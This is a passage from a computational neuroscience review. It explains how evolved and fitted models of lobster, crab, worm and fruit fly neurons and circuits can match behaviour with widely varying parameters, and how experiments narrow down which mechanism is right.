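A feature counted as a match if it was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce a matching rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength on the grid. The seventh, from the LP neuron to the PY neuron, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the matching circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

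The variety persisted under stricter criteria. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the matching circuits, with fast, medium and slow rhythms, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapse strengths still varied over the full range. The 2.2% figure depends on the grid, which contained only 16 model neurons, all selected because they behaved plausibly on their own.

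Evolved circuits can show similar variety. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes pyloric circuits evolved from CTRNNs, the simpler networks that Beer used. Even among circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters covered more than 94% of their allowed range.

### When the average of good models is bad

Averaging the parameters of models that share a behavior can produce a model that lacks it. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed this in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They generated 2,000 model neurons by choosing five maximal conductances at random. Of these, 164 were "one-spike bursters", which produce slow waves of voltage with a single spike on top of each. A model with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per wave.

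The reason is that a second spike requires both enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A one-spike burster can therefore have a high value of either, but generally not of both. As a simplification, suppose a cell fires several spikes per wave if its sodium conductance is above 100 and its potassium conductance is above 25. Models A and B below are two of the team's one-spike bursters, with the same values for the other three conductances:

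| Model | Sodium | Potassium | Spikes per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | One |
| B | 50 | 100 | One |
| Average of A and B | 225 | 60 | Several |

One of the 2,000 models had almost exactly these average values, 229 and 60.2, and fired two spikes per wave, though its other conductances were different. Crossover can fail for the same reason. A child with A's sodium conductance of 400 and B's potassium conductance of 100 would also fire several spikes.

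Even when Golowasch and colleagues sampled 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the average, allowing for correlations between the conductances, only 28% were one-spike bursters. Averaging did work for cells that fire two or more spikes per wave. Averaging is riskiest when researchers measure each conductance in a different group of cells, because the separate averages don't show which values occur together.

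### Right behaviour, wrong mechanism

A fitted model can predict a cell's response to familiar currents and still be wrong about what each channel does. Suppose a drug blocks the Kv3.1 channels in the accommodating cell. The model with a conductance of 218 would lose a major current, while the model with 6 would lose very little, so the two would probably respond differently. The original recordings don't show which response to expect from the real cell. In this case the model helps predict behaviour, but it doesn't help with functional decomposition.

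How widely a parameter varies does not reliably indicate whether it matters. Schuermann and Druckmann note that if behaviour depends on the sum of two conductances, each can vary widely as long as the other compensates, even though both are essential.

New experiments can distinguish between models that look alike. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022), injecting current into a rhythmic circuit can shift the timing of its neurons in ways that reveal the strengths of their connections. Schuermann and Druckmann suggest fitting a model separately to several kinds of stimulus and keeping only the parameter sets that work for all of them. Researchers can also test which changes a circuit tolerates. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reports that, in a modified version of the 2004 pyloric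 model, the rhythm survives changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels.

One reply is that real animals vary too, so there is no single correct set of values. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same identifiable neuron in 22 crab preparations. The largest value of each was about three to four times the smallest, although this type of neuron has a characteristic firing pattern. Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals may regulate the output of the whole circuit, with changes in some parameters making up for changes in others. If so, a varied collection of models describes the species better than a single best model.

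This is a good argument against looking for a single correct set of values, but it does not show that any particular model resembles any particular animal. A fourfold range is much narrower than the range of synapse strengths in the 2004 circuits, though synapses and potassium channels may not vary to the same extent. Real circuits must keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators alter their neurons, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out many of their circuits. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to learn how real circuits are built. Measuring several conductances in the same cell would give more direct evidence but is technically difficult.

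### Alternatives to evolution

Genetic algorithms are still a common way to fit neuron models, as *Optimization of an anatomically and electrically detailed rodent subthalamic nucleus neuron model* (2024) notes. Two newer approaches address different weaknesses.

Simulation-based inference estimates the full range of parameters that fit the data. The researcher simulates many parameter sets and trains a neural network on the results. Given the features of a real recording, the network estimates how probable each combination of parameters is. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) applied this method to a model of the crab's pyloric circuit with 31 free parameters, covering the neurons' own conductances and the synapses. An exhaustive search with only two values per parameter would need more than two billion simulations. Researchers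 can use the estimated distribution to study how parameters compensate for one another and whether one working circuit can change gradually into another without losing the rhythm.

The other approach is gradient descent, which requires a simulator that can calculate how the error changes with each parameter. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) introduced such a simulator, *Jaxley*, and compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm on the layer 5 cell. In two of the tests, they generated the target recordings with a model, so they knew the true parameter values.

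| Target | Free parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated recording from the cell body | 19 | Gradient descent needed almost ten times fewer simulations |
| Real recordings from four cells | 25 | The fits were of similar quality |
| Simulated recordings from every branch | 1,390 | The genetic algorithm's error was about 100 times higher, even with five times as many iterations |

The advantage of gradients therefore grows with the number of parameters. In a network with 3.2 million parameters, Jaxley calculated the whole gradient in 144 seconds. Estimating it by changing one parameter at a time would have taken more than two years.

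Gradient descent needs an error that varies smoothly, so it cannot use a feature like the number of spikes. For the first test, Deistler and colleagues instead used the average and standard deviation of the voltage in two time windows. Gradient descent also needs a single overall error, so the modeller must decide in advance how much weight to give each feature. It can also get stuck at a solution that is better only than its neighbours. A multi-objective evolutionary algorithm can use spike counts directly and returns a range of compromises between features. Jaxley can also run evolutionary algorithms, and the genetic algorithm in the second test used it.

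Degeneracy remains even when fitting is faster. For the model with 1,390 parameters, Deistler and colleagues also used a gradient-based sampling method to collect many parameter sets that matched the target. Some conductances, such as that of one sodium channel about 400 micrometres from the cell body, were very similar across the sets. Others varied widely, even though the target included the voltage in every branch of the cell.

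## Evolving the unknown parts of a worm's nervous system

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map, or connectome, of the connections between them. The map does not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the neuron that receives it. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, took the wiring of a small circuit from the map and used a genetic algorithm to fill in the missing values. They scored each candidate set of values by how well a simulated worm moved towards salt.

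The map leaves so much out because it comes from electron microscope images of sliced, dead tissue. Recording from living neurons is difficult because the worm is tiny and its body is under pressure. Researchers who fit models of single nerve cells can compare them with recordings of those cells, but Izquierdo and Beer had to rely mainly on the behaviour of the whole animal.

### Steering with a single sensor

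Salt helps the worm find food, because the bacteria it eats release salt. The worm reaches higher concentrations in two ways. It makes sharp, random turns more often when the salt concentration is falling (klinokinesis), and it curves gradually towards the side with more salt (klinotaxis). Izquierdo and Beer modelled klinotaxis.

To curve the right way, the worm has to tell which side has more salt, although it can only sample one point at a time. It crawls on its side and swings its head alternately towards its back (dorsal) and belly (ventral), so it can compare the concentrations from each swing.

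The work started from a simpler model that Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery published in 2010. *Computer Evolution of Chemotaxis in Model Nematodes* (Beer, 2011) describes the model as having two sensory neurons, two neck motor neurons and a regular oscillation that represented crawling. A genetic algorithm set the electrical properties. According to Izquierdo's *Research Statement*, building this model exposed a problem that nobody had discussed in print. The sensors have equivalent connections to the dorsal and ventral sides, so a change in salt sends the same signal to both. The evolved networks could still turn to one side because each motor neuron responded to the signal during only part of the head swing. But the model connected sensors directly to motor neurons, while in the worm other neurons lie between them.

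### Cutting the connectome down to ten neurons

To find those intermediate neurons, Izquierdo and Beer wrote a program that traces every path through the connectome from one set of neurons to another. They started with all the main chemical sensors and all the motor neurons of the head and neck, then narrowed the search.

| Paths included | Share of the worm's neurons | Share of its connections |
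|---|---|---|
| All chemical sensors to all head and neck motor neurons | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| The same, in at most five steps | 87.7% | 93.0% |
| Only ASE sensors to SMB motor neurons | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| ASE to SMB, in at most three steps | 7.6% | 3.8% |

Almost every neuron in the worm lies on some path from a chemical sensor to a neck muscle, so the wiring alone is little help in identifying the circuit. Izquierdo and Beer chose the two ASE neurons because worms can still find salt after experimenters kill their other chemical sensors. They chose the four SMB neurons because these control how widely the worm swings as it crawls. A path limit of three steps is the smallest that lets both sensors influence all four motor neurons.

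This left 23 neurons. Izquierdo and Beer then ignored connections with only one point of contact, on the assumption that more contacts mean a stronger influence. The remaining circuit has ten neurons, and signals pass through them in this order:

ASE (2 neurons) → AIY (2) → AIZ (2) → SMB (4)

Gap junctions also connect the two AIY neurons to each other and the two AIZ neurons to each other. These are direct electrical links that pull the voltages of each pair together. Earlier experiments had implicated both AIY and AIZ in klinotaxis. The pruning did not use that evidence, so their presence in the final circuit gives the method some support. The circuit is a deliberate simplification, since keeping the single-contact connections would add 13 neurons and 18 paths.

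### What evolution set, and how the worm scored

The neurons follow almost the same equation as those in Beer's circle-catching agent, with an extra term for gap junctions. The sensors respond to changes in salt:

signal = average concentration over the last N seconds − average over the M seconds before that

The left sensor, ASEL, passes on increases, and the right sensor, ASER, passes on decreases. If the average rises from 5 units to 6, ASEL sends a signal of 1 and ASER sends nothing.

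The simulated worm is a single point that moves at 0.022 centimetres per second. A sine wave with a period of 4.2 seconds drives the dorsal and ventral motor neurons half a cycle apart, and the worm turns at a rate proportional to the difference between their outputs. The genetic algorithm set 20 numbers, including the sign and strength of each chemical connection, the strength of the gap junctions, the neurons' biases, and the times N and M. Izquierdo and Beer made the dorsal and ventral sides identical to reduce the number of unknowns.

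Each trial began 4.5 centimetres from the point with the most salt, with the worm facing in a random direction. The score was the chemotaxis index:

CI = 1 − (1/T) ∫ h(t)/h(0) dt

Here h(t) is the worm's distance from the peak at time t, and T is the length of the trial, 500 seconds. A worm that stays where it started scores 0. One that travelled in a straight line to the peak would arrive after about 205 seconds and, if it stayed there, would score about 0.80, the highest score possible in this model. A candidate's fitness was its average score over 50 trials with gradients of different steepness.

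Izquierdo and Beer ran the search 100 times, each with 60 candidates and 300 generations. Seventeen runs failed to produce a network with an index of at least 0.5. The researchers analysed only the 27 networks that reached 0.75 or more, close to the ceiling. In longer trials, where time spent at the peak counts for more, these networks averaged about 0.87. They did equally well when the salt followed a bell-shaped curve, as in laboratory tests, instead of the cone used during evolution.

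The score rewarded only closeness to the peak, but the worms also moved realistically. They continually corrected their heading towards the peak, and their rate of turning rose in proportion to the difference in salt between their two sides. Real worms show similar relationships.

### How the best circuit steers

Each motor neuron's output flattens out when its input is very high or very low, so the neuron responds to a change in salt only when its input is between these extremes. In the best network, the sine wave moves the dorsal and ventral neurons in and out of this range at different times, so a signal that reaches both mainly changes the output of the one that is in range.

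An increase in salt reduces the difference between the dorsal and ventral outputs for about half a cycle, which makes the next turn shallower, while a decrease makes it sharper. Suppose the worm normally turns 40 degrees towards its back and then 40 degrees towards its belly. If it meets more salt while its head is moving towards its back, the next turn towards its belly might be 35 degrees, which leaves it heading 5 degrees further towards its back. If it meets less salt during the same movement, the next turn might be 45 degrees, which leaves it heading 5 degrees further towards its belly. A change in salt at the far end of a swing affects parts of both turns about equally, so the worm keeps its course.

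The neurons in the middle respond to different changes in salt. The left AIY neuron responds to small changes in either direction, and the right one only to large increases. The right AIZ neuron nevertheless responds to decreases, because it receives that information from the left AIZ neuron through the gap junction. When Izquierdo and Beer blocked this junction in the model, the two AIZ neurons responded to very different ranges of salt changes. Blocking the junction between the AIY neurons had almost no effect.

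The network does not depend on exact values. Changing any one of its parameters by up to 10% lowered its performance only gradually.

### How the other solutions differ

All 27 networks steer by the same principle, but their parameters vary widely, which is another case of degeneracy. The clearest difference is in the AIY neurons. Some respond differently to increases and decreases, some respond to only one of them, some respond to both in the same way, and some do not respond at all.

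| One AIY neuron | The other AIY neuron | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes increases from decreases | Responds to only one of them | 9 |
| Distinguishes increases from decreases | Responds to both in the same way | 9 |
| Distinguishes increases from decreases | Does not respond | 6 |
| Distinguishes increases from decreases | Distinguishes increases from decreases | 1 |
| Responds to only one of them | Responds to both in the same way | 2 |

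In contrast, every AIZ neuron in the 27 networks distinguishes increases from decreases. In 24 networks, the gap junction between the AIZ neurons widens their range more than the gap junction between the AIY neurons does.

Izquierdo and Beer also ran lesion tests. Silencing one AIZ neuron made steering substantially worse in all 27 networks. Silencing one AIY neuron severely impaired steering in most networks, but a few still steered well without it. The researchers concluded that a real worm probably needs both AIZ neurons but may not need both AIY neurons. The pruning partly explains the AIZ result, because it left each AIZ neuron as the only one that connects to two of the four motor neurons. A real worm has other routes for the signal.

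Features that all the solutions share can therefore come from shared assumptions, but they are still better candidates for testing than the details of any one network. *Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit* (Izquierdo, Williams and Beer, 2015) measured how information about salt passes through the same set of networks. The overall pattern was very similar across the networks, even though their parameters differed widely.

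### Experiments to choose between them

Izquierdo and Beer proposed five experiments, most of which were already feasible in 2013.

| Experiment | What the models suggest |
|---|---|
| Measure how sharply worms turn at different headings | Worms should turn more sharply when heading away from the peak |
| Kill a single AIY or AIZ neuron | Losing either AIZ neuron should impair steering; losing an AIY neuron may not |
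| Compare the loss of the left and right AIY neurons | Only one loss matters if one neuron does all the work; both matter, but unequally, if the neurons cover different ranges |
| Record the neurons' responses to changes in salt | The responses would show which connections excite and which inhibit |
| Block one gap junction at a time | The AIZ junction should matter more |

Experimenters had killed the left and right neurons of a pair together, so they couldn't tell whether the two had different functions. Nobody could yet block an individual gap junction in the worm.

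The recordings could help narrow down which connections excite and which inhibit. A signal from a sensor crosses three chemical connections, each of which can do either, so there are eight possible combinations. An even number of inhibitory connections preserves the direction of the signal and an odd number reverses it, so sensor activity raises the motor neuron's input in four combinations and lowers it in the other four. If experimenters knew when in the head swing the motor neuron is sensitive, they could rule out four.

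### Testing the predictions

The best-supported prediction is the steering principle. The University of Tokyo's *Follow the salt* (2024) describes experiments in which Ayaka Matsumoto, Yuichi Iino and colleagues held worms in a small device that left their heads free to swing. A drop in salt activated SMBD, the dorsal SMB neuron, only while the neck was bending towards the belly. When the team activated the neuron artificially at that point in the swing, the next bend towards the belly was shallower, which would turn the worm away from the side with less salt. Other experiments, in which researchers used light to switch an odour-sensing neuron on and off in time with the worm's movements, also support the idea that worms compare the two sides by swinging their heads.

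The match is not exact. In the best evolved network, a drop in salt on the belly side strengthens the next bend towards the back, whereas Matsumoto's team found a weaker bend towards the belly. Both changes turn the worm the same way. Because all 27 networks rely on a motor neuron that is sensitive at only one stage, the experiment supports the whole set but does not favour any one network.

Other measurements contradict the best network's connections between the neurons in between. In that network, AIY excites AIZ, so AIZ activity falls when salt falls. A 2014 experiment by Li and colleagues found that AIY inhibits AIZ, and Matsumoto's team recorded AIZ and the ASER sensor becoming more active at the same time when salt fell. If the signal travels from ASER through AIY to AIZ, ASER must therefore inhibit AIY. These results determine two of the three signs (excitatory or inhibitory) on the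 path from ASER to the motor neurons, which leaves two of the eight possible combinations.

Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, used the 2014 result to improve the model. They ran the search 100 times with AIY forced to inhibit AIZ, and repeated the search without that restriction. The best restricted network had a chemotaxis index of 0.877, and the best unrestricted one had 0.855.

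| | Best restricted network | Best unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ASER on AIY | Inhibits | Excites |
| Effect of AIY on AIZ | Inhibits | Inhibits |
| AIZ activity when salt falls | Rises, as in real worms | Falls |
| Chemotaxis index | 0.877 | 0.855 |

The best network from the unrestricted search also happened to have AIY inhibiting AIZ, though other good networks from that search had the opposite sign. It steered almost as well as the best network from the restricted search, but its AIZ neurons responded in the wrong direction. We therefore can't tell from a worm's path towards salt which network has the right mechanism. Many high-scoring networks could be ruled out using a single measured sign.

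### A connection that may change its sign

Real worms do not always prefer more salt. A well-fed worm moves towards the concentration at which it grew up, so it heads for less salt when its surroundings are saltier than that. Hironaka and Sumi proposed that the worm reverses its steering by making the inhibitory connection from ASER to AIY excitatory.

The proposal depends on glutamate, the chemical that ASER releases. Earlier experiments showed that ASER's baseline release is high if the worm grew up in saltier conditions than it is in now, and low if it grew up in less salty ones. AIY has one glutamate receptor that inhibits it and another that excites it. The inhibitory receptor reaches half its maximum response at 1.9 millimolar glutamate. Nobody has measured this value for the excitatory receptor, but a related receptor does so at 0.009 millimolar, which makes that one about 200 times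 as sensitive as the inhibitory receptor.

A simple response curve, in which a receptor's activity is the concentration divided by the sum of the concentration and its half-maximum value, illustrates the effect. Suppose a drop in salt makes ASER double its release:

| Baseline glutamate | Inhibitory receptor | Excitatory receptor | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.9 millimolar) | 50% → 67% | 99.5% → 99.8% | Inhibits AIY |
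| Low (0.009 millimolar) | 0.5% → 0.9% | 50% → 67% | Excites AIY |

At the high baseline, the excitatory receptor is already almost fully active, so extra glutamate acts mainly on the inhibitory one. At the low baseline, there is too little glutamate to affect the inhibitory receptor.

Hironaka and Sumi took their best network and changed the ASER–AIY connection from inhibitory to excitatory in small steps, changing nothing else and without modelling the receptors. The simulated worm gradually switched from turning towards more salt to turning towards less, as real worms do. The reversal was incomplete, because the ASEL sensor still steered the worm towards more salt. On some runs, the worm curved slightly towards the peak and then went straight past it.

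Starved worms largely stop steering by salt and spread out, and chemical signals released during starvation inhibit the SMB neurons. In the model, weakening the connections from AIZ to SMB, and the SMB neurons' connections to themselves, by 10% had an effect similar to that of starvation.

Experimenters have found that the connection from ASER to a different neuron, AIB, reverses sign in the way proposed for AIY, and that this changes how often the worm makes sharp turns. The evidence for AIY itself is indirect, and the estimate for the excitatory receptor comes from a relative.

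The journal *eLife* published the reviews alongside Hironaka and Sumi's paper. The first assessment called the investigation "incomplete", partly because the model left out newer findings and simplified the sensors. One reviewer pointed to a 2014 study in which killing AIY or AIZ had essentially no effect on how well worms reached their preferred salt concentration. Hironaka and Sumi replied that worms can also reach that concentration by making sharp turns, which could hide damage to their steering. They added that their minimal circuit has no backup routes, so it cannot be used to study the loss of a neuron.

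This reply is reasonable, but it means the lesion results don't test the model in its present form. The reviewer suggested adding the sharp turns to the model and repeating the test. After revisions, the editors called the findings "solid" and said they showed that a change of sign is possible. A reviewer still wanted experiments to verify some key assumptions, and Hironaka and Sumi agreed that the hypothesis needs these experiments.

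### Crawling, warmth and random turns

Researchers have used the same method for other behaviours. *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* (2022) describes 300 evolved networks, 108 of which met the standard for success. Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo (2021) used a stricter test for steering by temperature in *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans*. Izquierdo explains that their model worms had to match both normal behaviour and the changes that follow known genetic and neural manipulations. This reduces the risk of selecting a network that behaves normally for the wrong reasons.

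Models of crawling show that scoring circuits only on normal behaviour leaves much about how they work undetermined. A worm crawls by sending bends along its body, and biologists disagree about what produces the rhythm. In one set of models, Izquierdo and Beer gave the circuits input from sensors that detect how far the body is stretched, and evolved them to match the worm's speed. Feedback from these sensors was enough to start the rhythm in the head and carry it down the body, so no circuit had to generate a rhythm on its own.

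In *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (2018), Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer investigated the opposite possibility. They evolved a model of a repeating unit of the nerve cord along the worm's belly to match features of recorded neural activity. The unit could produce a rhythm without input from the body. In *A Neuromechanical Model of Multiple Network Rhythmic Pattern Generators for Forward Locomotion* (2021), the same researchers connected several such units to simulated muscles and a body. The simulated worm crawled forward even though they had deliberately left out stretch feedback.

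The worm's wiring is therefore compatible with both explanations, and these models can't show which one is right. Izquierdo thinks the worm most likely uses a mixture. The models do refute the argument that the nerve cord could not generate a rhythm because nobody had found an obvious circuit for one. A single evolved example proves that it is possible, even if the worm does it differently.

Izquierdo argues that the method also reduces human bias. Researchers usually tune a model by hand to support a hypothesis they already favour, whereas a search can find mechanisms that nobody had considered. But the search is limited to the circuit and body that the researchers give it. Izquierdo and colleagues have since connected the salt-steering circuit to a more realistic body to check some of their original simplifications.

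### Modelling the whole worm

Attempts to model the entire worm have faced the same shortage of measurements. An essay in *Asterisk* (2025), by a researcher who works on simulating the worm, recounts more than 25 years of these attempts. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University published a model that responded to virtual pokes on the head but did little else. The team had no measurements of the connections' properties, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. This is the same strategy as evolving the salt circuit, and it has the same weakness.

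OpenWorm, which began in 2010–2011, set out to build a complete, realistic and open-source model of the worm. It published papers and software, but according to *Asterisk*, a lack of data kept it from making substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain over the next ten years. Around 2011, David Dalrymple began Nemaload, a project to collect some of that data by using light to stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times. He abandoned it in 2012.

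BAAIWorm, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues published in 2024, combines detailed neuron models, the connectome and data on neural activity with a three-dimensional body in a simulated environment. Its worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as a real worm does. This achieves more than steering a single point, but as the unrestricted salt network shows, a realistic path is weak evidence that the connections inside the model are right. Other recent work improves the model of the body. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* (2025) represents it as 13 rigid rods joined by 12 pairs of muscles.

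The *Asterisk* essay sets a much higher standard. A good model should predict the future activity of a real nervous system from the same starting conditions, respond to a poke or a flash of light as the worm would, and stay accurate over time. Such a model would be close to what the State of Brain Emulation report calls an emulation. By 2025, no model of the worm had met that standard.

Salt memory shows why the connectome is not enough to model a whole worm. Two worms with the same wiring can steer in opposite directions because they grew up in different conditions. A whole-worm model that gives every connection a fixed sign would be unable to learn, and would be wrong about the connection from ASER to AIB and perhaps the one from ASER to AIY.

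Evolution alone is unlikely to supply the missing values. The salt circuit had only 20 unknowns, yet the search found 27 good solutions that differed in important ways, and the whole worm has more than 7,000 connections. The method is more useful for identifying which measurements, such as the sign of the connection from AIY to AIZ, would rule out the most alternatives. Researchers can then add each result to the model and search again.

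More of those measurements are now possible. The older technique of placing an electrode on each neuron can record about three neurons at once. Newer microscopes can film activity throughout the worm's brain using proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The *Asterisk* essay proposes recording thousands of worms this way and using symbolic regression to work out the properties of every neuron and connection. Izquierdo plans to use whole-brain recordings to narrow down the signs and strengths of the connections in his own models.

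## Fruit fly and whole-brain models: copying the mechanism or only the behaviour

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, more than 400 times as many as the worm's entire nervous system. Researchers have mapped the connections between nearly all of them, but the map leaves out most of the neurons' electrical and chemical properties, as the worm's map does. Modellers can wait for someone to measure those properties, or they can adjust the unknown values until the model does something a fly does. Adjusting the values produces a working model sooner, but the model may use a different mechanism from the fly's brain.

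### The minimum for a brain emulation

An emulation has to reproduce a brain's internal dynamics as well as its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues set five minimum requirements for a model of this kind:

- It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- It takes its connections from an accurate map of individual synapses.
- It represents diverse types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which have a voltage but no branches.
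- It runs on the timescale of individual spikes.

A model that meets all five can still be inaccurate, because accuracy depends on how well its predictions match measurements. The threshold for "nearly all" is 90% of neurons in the full text of the 2025 report but 95% in the summary on its website.

The main obstacle is a lack of data. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons. They usually captured 1 to 30 images per second, whereas some fly neurons fire more than 200 times per second. Flies are especially hard to image because air-filled tubes in their brains scatter light.

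Wiring is easier to obtain. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But electron microscope images show little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels. Mapping also destroys the brain, so researchers must record its activity first, and they have rarely done both in the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models "remain severely data-constrained". Computing power is less of a problem for insect models, since a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's nervous system.

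Adding detail to a model increases the number of unknowns. The evolved models of single nerve cells each had ten or more unmeasured conductances. At ten per neuron, a model of a fly's brain would have 1.4 million unmeasured conductances. Two fly models published in 2024 avoided this problem by using much simpler neurons. One model had a single adjustable value in total, and the other had 734.

### Simple neurons on measured wiring

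The model with one adjustable value comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It contains 127,400 neurons, with connections from the adult fly connectome. Software had predicted which chemical each neuron releases, and Shiu and colleagues used this to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. Every neuron obeys the same equations:

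dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g/τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it has received from other neurons. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage responds with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to rest. Each spike changes g in the receiving neuron by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, upwards for excitation and downwards for inhibition.

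With these values, a single spike that arrives through about 160 synapses at once makes a resting neuron fire. If spikes arrive 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough.

Shiu and colleagues set the adjustable value, 0.275, using the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, or mouthpart, when it tastes sugar. They chose it so that 100 spikes per second in the sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real wiring.

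The researchers then tested the model on individual types of neuron in the feeding circuit. The experiments in live flies used optogenetics, a technique for switching genetically modified neurons on or off with light.

| Question | Cell types tested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Do cells known to respond to sugar also respond in the model? | 10 | 10 |
| Can activating those cells trigger the proboscis? | 10 | 8 |
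| Are the cells that flies need for the sugar response also necessary in the model? | 5 | 3 |
| Does silencing the cell weaken the response to water, as predicted? | 6 | 5 |
| Does silencing the cell leave the response to water intact, as predicted? | 5 | 4 |

In a larger screen, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 would lift the proboscis, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 also lifted it. The model was right about 95% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right 87% of the time, because so few of the types have any effect. Across all 164 testable predictions, the model was right in 91% of cases, or 84% without the screen. The 84% is more informative, although the model did find ten of the 14 types that lifted the proboscis in the screen, and always answering "no" would have found none.

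Some of the model's predictions were surprising. Ir94e taste neurons, which respond to low concentrations of salt, inhibited MN9 in the model, even though researchers had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt. The inhibition was too weak to block a strong sugar signal. Experiments in flies confirmed both results.

The model also did well on a separate circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae. This was a fairer test because Shiu and colleagues had not used that circuit to set the model's adjustable value. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in the circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Despite the similar counts, the model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from flies matched this prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's signal, but nobody has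 yet tested that explanation in a fly.

The failures mostly involve things the model leaves out. Activating a cell called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, which releases the circuit from that cell's inhibition. Neurons in the model never fire without input, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. Another cell, Usnea, probably works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

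The model nearly meets the minimum requirements for an emulation. It has 127,400 neurons, about 91% of the 140,000 in a fly's brain, which passes one threshold for a whole brain but not the other. It also falls short because its neurons differ from one another only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

### Training the unknown values on a task

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models a smaller part of the brain and fits more of the model. The network covers the right eye's motion-detection pathways. These pathways consist of repeating columns, so the researchers assembled the wiring of a small region and copied it across 721 columns, giving 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

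Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage. For each pair of connected types, the model uses a single value for the strength of one synapse and multiplies it by the number of synapses the connectome shows between two neurons of those types. These assumptions leave 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million if the wiring were also unknown.

The researchers set the values by gradient descent. They showed the network clips from an animated film and trained it to help estimate how each part of the scene was moving. A second, smaller network converted the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only the activity at the current moment, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from flies. Izquierdo and Beer had used the same strategy to fill in the worm's salt circuit, but with a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent.

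Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models and compared their predictions with 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. The median prediction was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the best single model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones. They reproduced the main mechanism in T4, in which excitation arrives quickly and inhibition arrives late from one side. In the best group of models, the main error among the motion detectors' inputs was in the Tm4 cell, whose response to light had the wrong sign.

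Good performance on the task did not guarantee the right mechanism. The 50 models fell into three groups according to the behaviour of one subtype, T4c, which prefers upward motion in real flies:

| Direction that T4c prefers | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The average error of the "down" group is only 0.4% higher than that of the correct group. In those models, Mi4 and Mi9, two cells that inhibit T4c, have swapped roles. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. Once researchers know which way T4c is tuned, they can discard the other groups, and the remaining models are also right about Mi4 and Mi9.

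Lappalainen and colleagues also tested a network with the real wiring but random values for the unknown parameters. It still predicted well which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but it predicted responses to motion direction poorly. The wiring therefore accounts for much of the response to light and dark, but the network also needs training to predict responses to motion. Predictions also became poor when the researchers merged the cell types into three classes: excitatory, inhibitory and mixed.

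Shiu and colleagues had success with almost identical neurons, but many of their predictions concern whether a cell fires at all. Detecting motion depends on comparing signals that arrive at slightly different times, and Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be poor at precise timing.

| | Shiu and colleagues | Lappalainen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most of the brain | Motion pathways of one eye |
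| Neurons | 127,400 | 45,669 |
| Adjusted values | 1 | 734 |
| Method of setting them | Matching one known response | Training on a motion task |
| Evidence | Mostly experiments that activate or silence cells | Recordings from 26 earlier studies |

### How many neurons to record

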